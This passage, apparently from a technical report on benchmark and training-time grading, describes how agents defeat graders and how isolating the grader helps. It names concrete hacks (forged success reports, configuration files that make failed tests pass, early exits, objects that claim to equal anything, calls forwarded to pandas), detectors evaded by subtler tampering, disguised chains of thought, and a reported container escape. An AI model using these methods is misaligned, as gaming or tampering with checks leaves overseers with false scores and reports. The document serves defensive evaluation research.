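All of these limits protect credentials and systems better than they protect the verdict. An ABS reviewer with no secrets, no network access and no tools except the one that returns its verdict can still approve faulty slicing code because of a sentence in a comment. If its verdict is advisory, the result is a misleading review that a maintainer may recognize as wrong. If the approval counts and no person has to add another, only the test suite can still block the code. The sentence can't affect the tests, but the submitted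 code may be able to interfere with them while they run.

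## Grading outside the environment the agent controls

Submitted code can interfere with tests because the tests have to run it. When a grader evaluates `"abcdef"[::2]`, the agent has stopped working, but the interpreter it submitted is running alongside the tests.

Houlamy and colleagues designed their grading framework, SplitBench, around a property they call *verdict integrity*, which means that the agent's code may produce outputs, but only the grader decides whether they are right and the attempt passes. Neither a false report of success nor data crafted to break the grader may lead to a pass. This must hold even if the agent's code has taken over the entire environment that runs the tests.

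Ordinary tests don't meet this standard, because the agent's code often runs in the same process that compares the result with `"ace"`. Even if the comparison is correct, the agent's code may be able to read the expected value beforehand or change the report afterwards.

### Why a sandbox alone is not enough

A sandbox limits what code can reach outside it. Houlamy and colleagues sorted the documented attacks on graders into six classes, and most of these attacks don't need to reach outside:

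- Disclosure of evaluation information: the agent gets hold of expected answers or hidden tests.
- Forged observations: the agent's code reports a success, and the grader accepts the report without checking it.
- Tampering with acceptance checks: the agent changes the tests, the scoring code or the tools they depend on.
- Cross-case interference: something that one test leaves behind changes the result of another.
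- Malicious evidence: the agent's code returns data that crashes or exploits the program that judges it.
- Access-policy misuse: the agent reaches a network address the task doesn't require, or uses a permitted service for something the task doesn't require.

In one Terminal-Bench task, for example, the agent has to write a single file that works as both a Python program and a C program. The original tests run the Python program first and the compiled C program second, in the same environment, so the Python program can replace the compiled one before the tests run it. The sandbox does not prevent this because the benchmark puts both programs inside it. A virtual machine enforces its outer boundary more reliably than a container does, but it would not prevent this either.

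Zheng and colleagues found that restricting the operating-system functions and privileges available in a container removed only about 2% of the exposure they identified, and blocking network access also removed about 2%. A separate environment for the grader removed 82% to 95% of the exposure on each of the four dimensions where it helped most. Hiding the grader's files until grading began achieved most of the reduction in leaked answers on its own.

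Grading outside the agent's environment still depends on the agent being unable to escape its sandbox. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations exploited a known Linux kernel flaw to act outside a container, and agents in the same incident broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A similar escape would also defeat SplitBench, which relies on containers to enforce its boundaries.

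### Where the tests run and where the answers are

Benchmarks can run the agent's code in a shared container, in a fresh container, or in a fresh container while making the grading decision elsewhere.

| | Shared container | Fresh container | Decision outside the container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's code runs during grading | Where the agent worked | In a clean copy with the agent's files added | In a clean copy with the agent's files added |
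| Where the expected answers are | In that container | In that container | With a grader outside it |
| What determines the verdict | The tests' report | The tests' report | The grader's comparison of returned values |
| Example | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | DeepSWE | SplitBench |

A shared container gives the agent the most opportunities to tamper with grading, since every tool it replaced and every program it left running is still there when grading starts. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten popular benchmarks with BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark computes its scores, look for flaws, and write an exploit that raises the score without solving any task. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model in a normal evaluation.

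The exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. The score on AgentBench stayed below 90% because its tasks were too varied for one exploit to work on all of them. These scores show that the benchmarks can be exploited but don't measure how often agents do so. The audit found 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Flaws caused by the agent and evaluator sharing an environment were less common than some other kinds, but they tended to expose every task.

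Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch the flaws. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked the patched benchmarks, only four patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable, which Wang and colleagues attribute to designs that a patch can't correct, such as running the agent and the evaluator together. On four benchmarks with better designs, up to three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on two of them.

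#### What a fresh container adds

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, moved the grader for each of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks to a fresh container, which receives only a specified set of the agent's output files. GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, then alternated between attacking the new grader and repairing it. Finally, stronger models tried to cheat on the original tasks, the tasks with only a fresh container, and the repaired tasks. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 cheated successfully per attempt.

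| What the attacker knew | Original | Fresh container | Fresh container and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| The task and published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The task and the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Moving grading to a fresh container worked well against published exploits, probably because many of them relied on the old setup. It made almost no difference against an attacker who could read the grader's code. With that access, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded slightly more often than before the move (89.9% compared with 82.4%). Much of the protection therefore came from the attacker not knowing how the new grader worked.

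The repairs helped against all three kinds of attack and had little effect on honest work. When Opus 5 tried to solve the tasks, its pass rate fell only from 93.1% to 91.2%. For a task in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, the new sandbox at first received the whole working directory, including test files that could replace the genuine ones. The repair let through only the file where the agent was supposed to fix the bug.

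Even after the repairs, Opus 5 succeeded in 63.1% of its attempts when it could read the grader. Houlamy and colleagues note that the verdict still comes from the container where the agent's code runs. Weak tests presumably also account for some of these successes.

Moving the scoring program out of the agent's environment doesn't solve the problem if the program still relies on results from inside it. Inspect AI, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, runs the scorer on the host machine, outside the agent's sandbox. But a scorer that needs to run the agent's code typically does so in that same sandbox, so the results are only as reliable as the sandbox. As a compromise, Harbor added a tool in October 2026 that runs submitted code inside the grading container as a user with few privileges. The expected answers are also in that container, so their secrecy depends on file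 permissions.

### How SplitBench grades a slice

SplitBench splits each test in two. One part, the *adapter*, runs the agent's code and returns what came out. The other, the *Oracle*, holds the hidden data outside the container and decides. For the slice task, grading has five steps:

1. When the agent stops, SplitBench compares the interpreter's repository with the original and captures the files that changed. It leaves out Go test files and the build cache.
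2. It replays the changes by copying those files onto a clean copy of the task's original environment, and builds the interpreter there.
3. The Oracle sends a list of ABS expressions, including `"abcdef"[::2]`, without the expected results. The adapter evaluates each expression with the agent's interpreter.
4. The adapter returns the type and value of each result, such as the string `"ace"`, or an error message.
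5. The Oracle compares the results with the expected values it holds.

The full task has 109 such inputs, taken from the benchmark's own 12 tests. Some should produce an error. For instance, a step of zero must give the message "slice step cannot be 0".

Suppose the interpreter still can't handle steps, and its code takes over the adapter. Reporting that all tests passed won't earn a pass, because the Oracle checks for values in a fixed format. The code can return any values, but it passes only if they are correct for expressions it first receives during grading. It can't send the expressions anywhere, because the container has no network connection and SplitBench destroys the container afterwards.

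Steps 1 and 2 deal with anything else the agent did. For example, the replaced download utility that defeated a Terminal-Bench task would be outside the directories SplitBench captures, so it would never reach grading. SplitBench also runs each test, or each group of tests that the original benchmark runs together, in its own fresh container, so in the task that combines Python and C, the Python side can't replace the compiled C program.

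The Oracle also needs protection from the values it receives. While adapting one task, the researchers' AI agents wrote an Oracle that reserved memory based on a number reported by the submitted code. A huge number could have exhausted the host's memory. A reviewing agent caught the mistake, and every Oracle now runs under a memory limit. SplitBench rejects oversized or malformed results, and if a result crashes the Oracle, the attempt fails. If the container software fails, the attempt gets no verdict.

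Tasks that need no execution, such as the chess task, are simpler, because the agent's code has no opportunity to interfere.

Only the hidden data and the random seed that some tests use to generate inputs have to stay secret. The grading code can be public, which is an advantage because agents may go to great lengths to find out how a hidden grader works. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than at stealing answer keys.

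### Converting existing benchmarks

A secure grading design is more useful if existing benchmarks can be converted to it. Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents convert tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1 to SplitBench while keeping the original tests and expected values. The agents converted 180 of 202 tasks, at a median cost of about $10 each. One agent wrote each conversion and another looked for faults in it. The second agent reported findings on 173 of the 180 tasks, including at least one security problem in each of 67 tasks, so a single pass by one agent would not have been enough.

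Fourteen of the other 22 tasks don't fit the design. Some require a running server, which a set of captured files can't represent. Others set a speed target, and code that controls its environment can falsify a time measured there. The remaining eight failed for other reasons, such as the size of the task.

The converted tasks gave the same verdicts as the originals in 98.7% of the 1,374 comparisons, all except the 18 disagreements described earlier. Another seven comparisons are missing because two conversions wrongly rejected the agent's files. Counting those as disagreements lowers the agreement rate to 98.2%.

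SplitBench accepted none of the 429 tampering attempts mentioned earlier, 230 of which got past the original graders. But SplitBench only admitted conversions that rejected all of these attacks, so this result was guaranteed. The comparison is better evidence that the original graders were weak than that SplitBench is strong.

The conversions also make an exception to verdict integrity. Many DeepSWE tasks include regression tests, sometimes thousands, which check that existing features still work. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, the Oracle accepts the test program's own report for these tests, because splitting each one would take a lot of resources. The agent's code could forge that report. It would still need to return the right values for the new feature, but a submission that broke an existing feature might pass.

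### What got past SplitBench

A separate campaign provides stronger evidence: Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pass each of the 180 tasks without solving it, once with only a description of SplitBench and once with the code of the task's adapter and Oracle as well. It never received the hidden data. The model's safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. SplitBench rejected 117 of the 139 completed attempts (84%) with the description alone, and 126 of 168 (75%) with the grading code. The remaining 64 completed attempts passed.

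| Why the attempt passed | Description only | Grading code too | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 | 47 |
| Answers already public | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Faked implementation | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Error in the conversion | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the 307 attempts were independent, zero successes through SplitBench itself would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1%. That bound applies only to similar attackers. The instructions prohibited escaping the container, gaining extra privileges and attacking the programs that control network access, so the campaign provides no evidence about those routes.

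A careful human reader could have seen the two conversion errors. One conversion didn't grade the server that the task asked for. In the other, the attacker read the winning moves in a comment in the Oracle's code for the chess task. The moves were supposed to be only in the hidden data, but nobody had removed them from the comment.

The 12 passes through public answers show that hiding data can protect only new test inputs. Both benchmarks have already published their tests and solutions, so a model may remember them from training or find them on a website it is allowed to visit.

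#### Weak tests

The 47 submissions that passed because of weak tests came from 34 tasks. Houlamy and colleagues regraded them with the original graders, which accepted 40 and rejected the other seven for unrelated reasons. The weakness was therefore in the tests, which SplitBench had not changed.

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must report the number of tokens in a dataset, and the test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file. One attempt wrote every number below ten million to the file. The right answer stayed secret in the Oracle, which ran the comparison exactly as the test specified. In two image-rendering tasks, a test based on a similarity score accepted a picture of a single pixel.

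Better tests could have caught these attempts. The grader could require the answer file to contain exactly one number and check an image's size before comparing its contents. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. One DeepSWE task requires code that converts a data structure into a form that a program can store and later restore. The original test checks storing and restoring in one process, so a submission passed by returning a reference to the structure in memory without storing anything. A stronger test would store the data in one environment and restore it in another, but SplitBench doesn't support tests that span separate runs.

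### A solution that used another library's answers

In one of the three faked implementations, the task was to add rolling-window statistics, such as a moving average, to narwhals, a Python library for tabular data. The adapter has to load the library to test it, so the submitted code ran inside the adapter's process. Instead of implementing the feature, the code forwarded the tests' calls to pandas, another library that already computes these statistics. The values were correct, and the Oracle accepted them.

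By the definition of verdict integrity, the agent's code did not decide the verdict. It supplied values, and the Oracle would have rejected the attempt if pandas had returned a wrong average. But the pass was false, because narwhals hadn't gained the feature. The redirection worked only with this adapter, so anyone who installed the submitted library would have found the statistics missing.

The agent did control the check in the broader sense, since it used its access to the adapter to change the verdict without improving the library. Verdict integrity doesn't rule out such control. It ensures that the returned values are the expected ones, but it doesn't establish which code computed them. The same could happen with the slice task, because ABS copies Python's slice notation. Code that had taken over the adapter might get `"ace"` from Python while the interpreter remained unfinished.

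The case would be less clear if the agent had written narwhals functions that openly call pandas, because users would then get correct statistics. Whether this solves the task would depend on what the maintainers allow. A task author who objects could say so and remove pandas from the test environment, provided the tests don't need it for anything else.

In another faked implementation, for a networking task, the submitted code prevented the tests from running and wrote the results itself. The tests expected outcomes such as an error or a blocked call, which the attacker could predict from the task and the Oracle's code. The Oracle compared the results outside the container, but it couldn't check whether any call had been blocked. Unlike a correct moving average, which something has to compute, a report of a blocked call can be written without blocking anything. Comparing values outside the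 container therefore gives little protection if the values are easy to guess.

### Hidden tests and their limits

Hidden tests can also miss a bad solution when they resemble the visible ones. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder where it could read and edit the visible tests. The researchers held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

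Three coding agents, running on models from 2025, attempted the 145 problems whose tests matched their descriptions. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded test answers in 0.7% of them and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2.1%. Google's Gemini CLI edited the testing script in one case, although its solution was correct and also passed the original script. Restoring the original script before grading would have produced the right verdict without any need to determine why the agent edited it.

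Claude Code also submitted *heuristic* solutions to 20.7% of the problems. These work for many inputs but not all, such as code that solves small cases correctly but always answers zero for large ones. Gabor and colleagues classify this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, since it may be the agent's best effort.

The held-out tests did not reliably identify reward hacking. Across the three agents, nine solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Of these, four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, three were heuristics, and only two were reward hacking. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every test, including the held-out ones, because the problem's tests covered the possible inputs poorly. Holding out a random part of a test suite prevents an agent from copying the answers to those tests, but that part has the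 same gaps as the rest of the suite.

Tests can also be too strict. On nine other problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem description, and the three agents hard-coded answers in four, three and two of them. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the pattern makes sense because a genuine solution may be unable to pass such a test.

An LLM judge that read the final code did better than the hidden tests. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution and caught every case the researchers knew of. However, the 308 submissions included only 12 confirmed cases, and contest solutions are short. A faked feature in a large repository would probably be harder to spot.

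### When there is no expected value to compare

SplitBench depends on results that a program can compare with stored answers. Many tasks in *sudo L7* have no such result. In one, the user asks the agent to fix a typo in a file that configures cloud servers, and deploying the fix could replace the load balancer, which distributes traffic among the servers. A good agent warns the user of this risk before anyone deploys the fix. Of the 374 criteria that can cause an attempt to fail in this benchmark, 203 concern something other than whether the code works.

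An AI grader therefore reads the record of the agent's session, inspects and runs the agent's code, and judges each criterion. It works in the agent's container, the arrangement BenchJack exploited in other benchmarks. For 44 of the 60 tasks, a program also runs tests or similar checks, but their output is only evidence for the grader. If an agent rewrites the tests to always pass, the grader sees the rewritten tests next to the result. A forged report no longer passes automatically, but the grader has to notice the forgery.

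Besides protecting its grading program and criteria, the benchmark limits the container's network access to the services that run the models. It also withholds project history after the starting version, because the agent might find a solution there. The grader ignores instruction files that the agent leaves behind. The benchmark puts tags around the test output so that text imitating the grading prompt doesn't become part of the prompt. It also records signs of tampering, such as altered system packages.

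These measures block many known attacks, but they don't provide verdict integrity in Houlamy and colleagues' sense, which must hold even if the agent's code controls the environment. The benchmark's validity study measured how often model graders agreed with software engineers. It did not test whether an agent could deceive or disable the grader.

A benchmark like this could run the AI grader in a clean container, with a copy of the agent's files and session record. That would keep the grader away from any processes the agent left running and any tools it altered. The benchmark could also check whether the code works by comparing values outside the agent's environment, as SplitBench does. For the other criteria, the grader would still have to read what the agent wrote.

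## Isolating the grader during training

A false pass in a benchmark adds one undeserved point to a score. When the verdict is used as a training reward, a false pass also makes the model more likely to repeat the behaviour that earned it, so an exploit first found by chance can become routine. Getting a high reward by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task is called *reward hacking*.

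Training also gives a model many chances to find a flaw. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a language model for coding and reasoning that made over 100 million attempts at tasks during four weeks of reinforcement learning. If every task had contained a flaw that the model hit once in a million attempts, it would have hit the flaw about 100 times, even before any reward made hitting it more likely.

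The strength of the reinforcement depends on how many other attempts succeed. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task, and usually divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If a share *s* of the attempts get a 1 and the rest get a 0, each successful attempt has a weight of

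√((1 − *s*) / *s*)

When three of eight attempts at the slice task pass, the weight is about 1.3. When the task is too hard for the model and the only pass comes from tampering with the test, the weight is about 2.6. GRPO therefore reinforces a hack most strongly when few honest solutions also pass. Consistent with this, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a small model hacked less when its training included easier problems.

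### Tampering with a reward and exploiting a bad one

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward a designer intends from the reward an agent observes. *Reward tampering* is when an agent inappropriately influences the process that produces the observed reward. The agent can change the reward function or the information that function receives about the world. The definition excludes *gaming*, in which the agent collects undeserved reward without changing the process.

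In the ABS task, an agent tampers with the reward function if it rewrites the test, and with the information the function uses if it forges the test output. If the agent instead writes an interpreter that returns `"ace"` for one expression and can't slice anything else, it is gaming the reward without tampering, because the test still runs as written. Isolating the grader can prevent tampering, but preventing gaming usually requires better tests.

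Wong and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in three settings. In a coding task, the model learned to replace the function that ran the tests. In a medical chat, it learned to agree with patients' wrong diagnoses, for which the grader gave half marks. In a biography-writing task, it learned to invent facts because the reward increased with the number of facts. A grader that never called the model's own version of the test function would have prevented the coding hack. Isolation would not have prevented the other two behaviors, which resulted from what the designers chose to reward.

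Everitt and colleagues analyse when an agent has a reason to tamper. They say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause something if it can cause it and doing so would increase its observed reward. In their example, an agent on a grid is meant to bring diamonds to a goal area. One tile stores the reward for a diamond and another stores the reward for a rock, and the agent can switch each value between −1 and +1 by standing on its tile. The initial settings wrongly reward rocks, but visiting the user corrects them. An ordinary agent that maximises observed reward sets both values to +1 and collects both diamonds and rocks.

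One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing directly from changing its future one. This works only if the agent also ignores how a new reward function would change its later behaviour. An agent that considers this will avoid the user, keep the faulty settings and collect rocks, while one that ignores it will accept the correction and collect diamonds. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent. If others could inspect the function, for example, the agent might have reason to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

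### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes *decoupled approval*, a method for training agents that can influence their own feedback. The feedback is *approval*, a supervisor's score for how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It executes one and is trained only on the feedback for the other.

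In one example, an agent can either work or tamper. The supervisor scores working at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to the feedback the system records at that step.

| Action executed | Action the feedback is about | Recorded feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 |

In ordinary training, the feedback is always about the executed action, so working receives feedback of 1 and tampering receives 10. With decoupling, all four combinations of executed action and rated action occur. If the agent chooses to tamper with probability *q*, the average feedback is 1 + 10*q* for working and 10*q* for tampering, so working averages 1 more for any *q*.

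The average training update shows the same thing. With two actions, it changes the agent's preference for working in proportion to *q*(1 − *q*) times the gap in average feedback. The gap is 1 − 10 = −9 in ordinary training, which pushes the agent towards tampering, and +1 with decoupling. A single step can still reinforce tampering if the agent happens to both execute it and get feedback on it, but the corruption cancels out over many steps.

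This cancellation works only if tampering inflates the feedback on every action equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to feedback about tampering. Its average score is then 10*q*, compared with 1 for working. Training therefore favours working while the agent tampers less than 10% of the time and favours tampering above that. The researchers suspect the method can tolerate such tampering if the agent is unlikely enough to choose it at each step. The method also needs accurate approval, and the agent can't learn anything if tampering replaces all feedback with a constant.

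The test of decoupled approval used a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples and the distance between two blocks recorded its feedback. The agent could tamper with that feedback by pushing the blocks. An ordinary agent tampered in 78% of episodes, and a version with decoupled approval did so in 6%, the same as an agent trained on rewards it couldn't corrupt. Approval without decoupling reduced tampering to 18%, so decoupling accounts for only part of the improvement. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment gives little evidence about how well human supervisors would do.

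Decoupled approval needs a supervisor who can score an action that nobody carries out. A person or a model might do this for a proposed shell command, but a test suite has to run the code. Developers who train models on coding tasks therefore mostly try to remove the opportunity to tamper with the grader.

### What a leaky grader teaches

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught a model ways to defeat coding tests, through its prompt or through training on synthetic documents, and then trained it on coding tasks where those hacks worked. The model learned to hack the tests and also began to misbehave elsewhere, such as by pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage. According to *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani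 and colleagues, 2026), the model sometimes combined misaligned reasoning with final answers that looked safe.

Three measures reduced the wider misbehaviour: preventing the hacks, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The last, *inoculation prompting*, worked even though the model still learned to hack, so the harm seems to depend partly on how the model interprets the hack, as well as on the false pass itself. However, an inoculated model still doesn't learn to do the task, and only preventing the hacks solves both problems.

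The researchers gave the model knowledge of the hacks, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to this outcome. Wong and colleagues warn that such priming may affect how well results carry over to other settings. Their own, much smaller model hacked without priming, but they did not look for the same range of misbehaviour.

#### Hacks that pass from one agent to another

Hu and colleagues used a similar design with four open-weight models (models anyone can download), and then asked whether other agents would pick up the hacks. They graded each solution in two ways. The *leaky evaluator* ran a standard Python test framework that also loaded files the model had written, which allowed three known hacks:

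- ending the test program early with a report of success
- returning an object that claims to equal anything
- adding a configuration file that makes failed tests count as passed

The *strict evaluator* ran the solution in a separate process without the framework and compared the returned values as text. The researchers counted a solution as a confirmed hack if it contained one of the three mechanisms, passed the leaky evaluator and failed the strict one.

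Only the leaky evaluator supplied the training reward. All four models learned to hack, and their pass rates rose well above their pass rates under the strict evaluator. When the prompt described the hacks and prohibited them, the models still hacked, but later and less often.

The researchers then showed other agents passing solutions from two of these models as examples for new tasks. They didn't retrain the other agents, which had only the code to imitate. The table gives the share of these agents' solutions that were confirmed hacks, for five of the fourteen models tested.

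| Model shown the examples | Configuration-file hack, 3 examples | Configuration-file hack, 10 examples | Early-exit hack, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The configuration-file hack probably spread more easily because the file looks like ordinary test infrastructure, while an early exit has no obvious connection with solving the task. Low rates had different causes. Some weaker models may not have understood the hack or been able to reproduce it, whereas GPT-5.5 clearly had the ability. After ten configuration-file examples, GPT-5.5 still hacked in about 25% of episodes where its first attempt had failed and it could revise its code using the test output.

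Hu and colleagues also worked out when a hack will spread along a chain of agents that each learn from the previous one's passing code. Let *k* be the number of examples, *θ* the chance that an agent adopts the hack when exactly one example contains it, and *u* its chance of passing when none does. While hacks are rare, each step multiplies their share of the passing code by

*R* = *kθ* / *u*

With five examples and a 10% chance of adoption, *R* is about 0.6 if agents pass 80% of the time, so the hack dies out. If they pass only 25% of the time, *R* is 2 and the hack doubles at each step. Hard tasks again favour hacking, this time because there are too few honest solutions to dilute it. In nine chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, the comments justifying early-exit hacks also became more frequent and more persuasive along the chain.

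All of these confirmed hacks failed the strict evaluator, so a team that used that evaluator to decide which code to share would not have shared them. The study instead tested having another model review the code. A separate verifier blocked most hacks, but most verifiers let more hacks through when they could see that the solution had passed the leaky evaluator. Even the verifiers that accepted almost no hacks rejected some genuine solutions.

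### Safeguards in current training runs

For Beam's software tasks, Reflection tests the agent's code changes in a separate environment. This is closer to the fresh container described earlier than to split grading, since the submitted code presumably still runs beside the tests. Reflection also removes later commits and other files that could reveal the reference solution. If a submission passes, a model judge examines the code and the tests for signs of hacking, and a successful hack gets a reward of zero.

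Reflection originally ran the agent and the grader in the same environment for its synthetic command-line tasks, following an older version of the Harbor format. It switched to separate environments after finding that the shared setup was generally not robust to reward hacking.

Reflection also tests command-line tasks for reward hacks before training. An agent with a list of known kinds of hack tries to get full marks for an insufficient solution, and Reflection discards every task where it succeeds. A script that does nothing must score 0 five times in a row, and the reference solution must score 1 five times. If a new hack turns up during a training run, Reflection removes the affected tasks. A benchmark can't remove tasks as freely, because its scores would no longer be comparable.

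Other developers have found that leaked solutions need as much attention as tampering. During early experiments for *Maco-RL* (2026), a method for training agents on mixed tasks, models retrieved fixes from the project's history and copied code from leftover build files. The developers removed these sources, and isolated and restored the protected test files. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another language model, describes deleting all history after the starting version. But some of the model's agents had looked outside the repository, for example by downloading the latest version of the library they were supposed to fix. Deleting local history doesn't prevent that, so the environment also needs network restrictions.

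### Keeping the chain of thought away from graders

OpenAI's policy is also to keep a reasoning model's *chain of thought* away from the graders that compute rewards during reinforcement learning. The chain of thought is the reasoning the model writes out before it acts or answers. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, an OpenAI statement from May 2026, explains that a model may learn to write misleading reasoning if the reward depends on its chain of thought.

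This would deprive OpenAI of a useful source of evidence. In March 2025, OpenAI's *chain of thought monitoring* described a monitor that read an agent's reasoning along with its actions and outputs and was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert unit tests. OpenAI still relies on such monitoring and announced in August 2026 that it was expanding it. Unlike most isolation, which protects a grader from the model, this rule protects the evidence from the pressure a grader would put on it.

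Developers can accidentally let a grader see a model's chain of thought. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined a case in which this had affected rewards during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that the mistake had not made the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, according to Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time. An automated test that searches the grader's input for reasoning text would be a sensible precaution.

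Leaving the chain of thought ungraded doesn't guarantee that it will be informative. Hu and colleagues rewarded only the format of their models' reasoning, yet the reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the confirmed hacks by the two Qwen models and nearly all of those by the Llama and Gemma models. Larger models may reason more openly than these fairly small ones, but a clean-looking chain of thought is still weak evidence that the code contains no hack.

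### Whether stricter grading teaches subtler hacks

Closing one loophole might only teach a model to find another that is harder to notice. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that agents discovered more complex, harder-to-detect hacks as OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning. This gives the worry some anecdotal support, but the observation is about more training and doesn't isolate the effect of stricter grading.

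Uesato and colleagues tested a stricter reward by training a detector to recognise tampering. They penalised the agent when the detector flagged possible tampering, and ended the episode when the detector's confidence was fairly high. The detector had caught every episode with tampering by a separate agent. But the agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks a little at a time, and by the end of training it tampered in 84% of episodes, often without triggering the detector.

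Wong and colleagues got a similar result with language models. When they penalised hacks that an LLM judge flagged, most training runs still ended in hacking. The share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without the judge to 29% with it, and such explanations made the judge slightly more likely to miss a hack. The researchers also simulated monitors with purely random errors. These worked at least as well as the real monitors even when they were less accurate, since random errors contain no pattern for a model to learn. Nobody could use such a monitor in practice, because it starts from the correct labels, but the comparison shows that accuracy measured before training can be a poor guide to how well a monitor works during training.

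Both experiments penalised hacks that the detector caught, but the hacks it missed still worked. A hack that a barrier blocks completely gets no more reward than any other failure, so training has no partial success to reinforce. The objection therefore seems much stronger against detectors than against isolation.

Even with the grader isolated, a model may exploit whatever the barrier leaves open. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen models passed the strict evaluator on some tasks, but mostly by hard-coding answers to test cases. The researchers never used the strict evaluator as a reward, so we don't know whether training against it would have produced more hard-coding, more genuine solutions, or both.

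Reflection's combination of a separate environment and a model judge makes sense because the environment blocks many kinds of tampering outright, leaving less for the judge to catch. But the judge's verdict affects the reward, so Beam could in principle have learned to write hacks that the judge misses. Wong and colleagues found that frequent or heavy penalties suppress hacking more but carry a greater risk of teaching evasion. Reflection gives a detected hack zero reward, which is at least milder than a negative reward.

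A developer can also keep one detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to release the model, an option that Uesato and colleagues mention. The model then gets no reward for evading that detector. But some of the pressure to evade it returns if the developer keeps adjusting and retraining until a model passes.

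## Using one model to generate and another to evaluate

Even a detector kept out of training can miss the faults it looks for. If an AI agent writes the ABS slicing code and the same model reviews it, the reviewer may miss a fault for the same reason the agent did. It may also be more lenient because the work is its own. A team can separate the reviewer from the author in several ways, the easiest of which is to run the review in a new conversation.

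### Degrees of separation

The *turns* of a conversation with a language model are the user's messages and the model's replies. A model's *context* is the text it can read when it writes a reply. A developer who wants to evaluate the slicing code can choose among five degrees of separation between generator and evaluator.

| Degree | How the evaluator gets the code | What this removes |
|---|---|---|
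| Same turn | The model writes the code and rates it in one reply | Nothing |
| Later turn | The user asks for a rating once the model has finished | The mixing of writing and rating in one reply |
| Fresh context, same model | A new conversation presents the code in the user's message | The earlier conversation, and with it the implication that the evaluator wrote the code |
| Different model | Another model from the same developer reads the code | The evaluator's own output, and faults peculiar to one model |
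| Different developer | Another company's model reads the code | Much of the training data and methods that one company's models share |

The last two rows assume that the evaluator also starts from a fresh context. If a different model reads the whole conversation, the generating model's arguments can still influence its evaluation. A fresh context doesn't include the user's original request, so the developer has to supply it along with the code.

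Switching to another model from the same company may not make the evaluator neutral. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which examines judges that never score their own outputs, cites earlier work that adjusted for quality and still found that judges favored models from their own family. Models from different developers also make some of the same mistakes, so the benefit of the last two degrees depends on how independent the models' errors are.

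### Why a model may rate its own work highly

Suppose a model compares its own slicing function with another model's and prefers its own. There are three possible reasons, and they need different responses:

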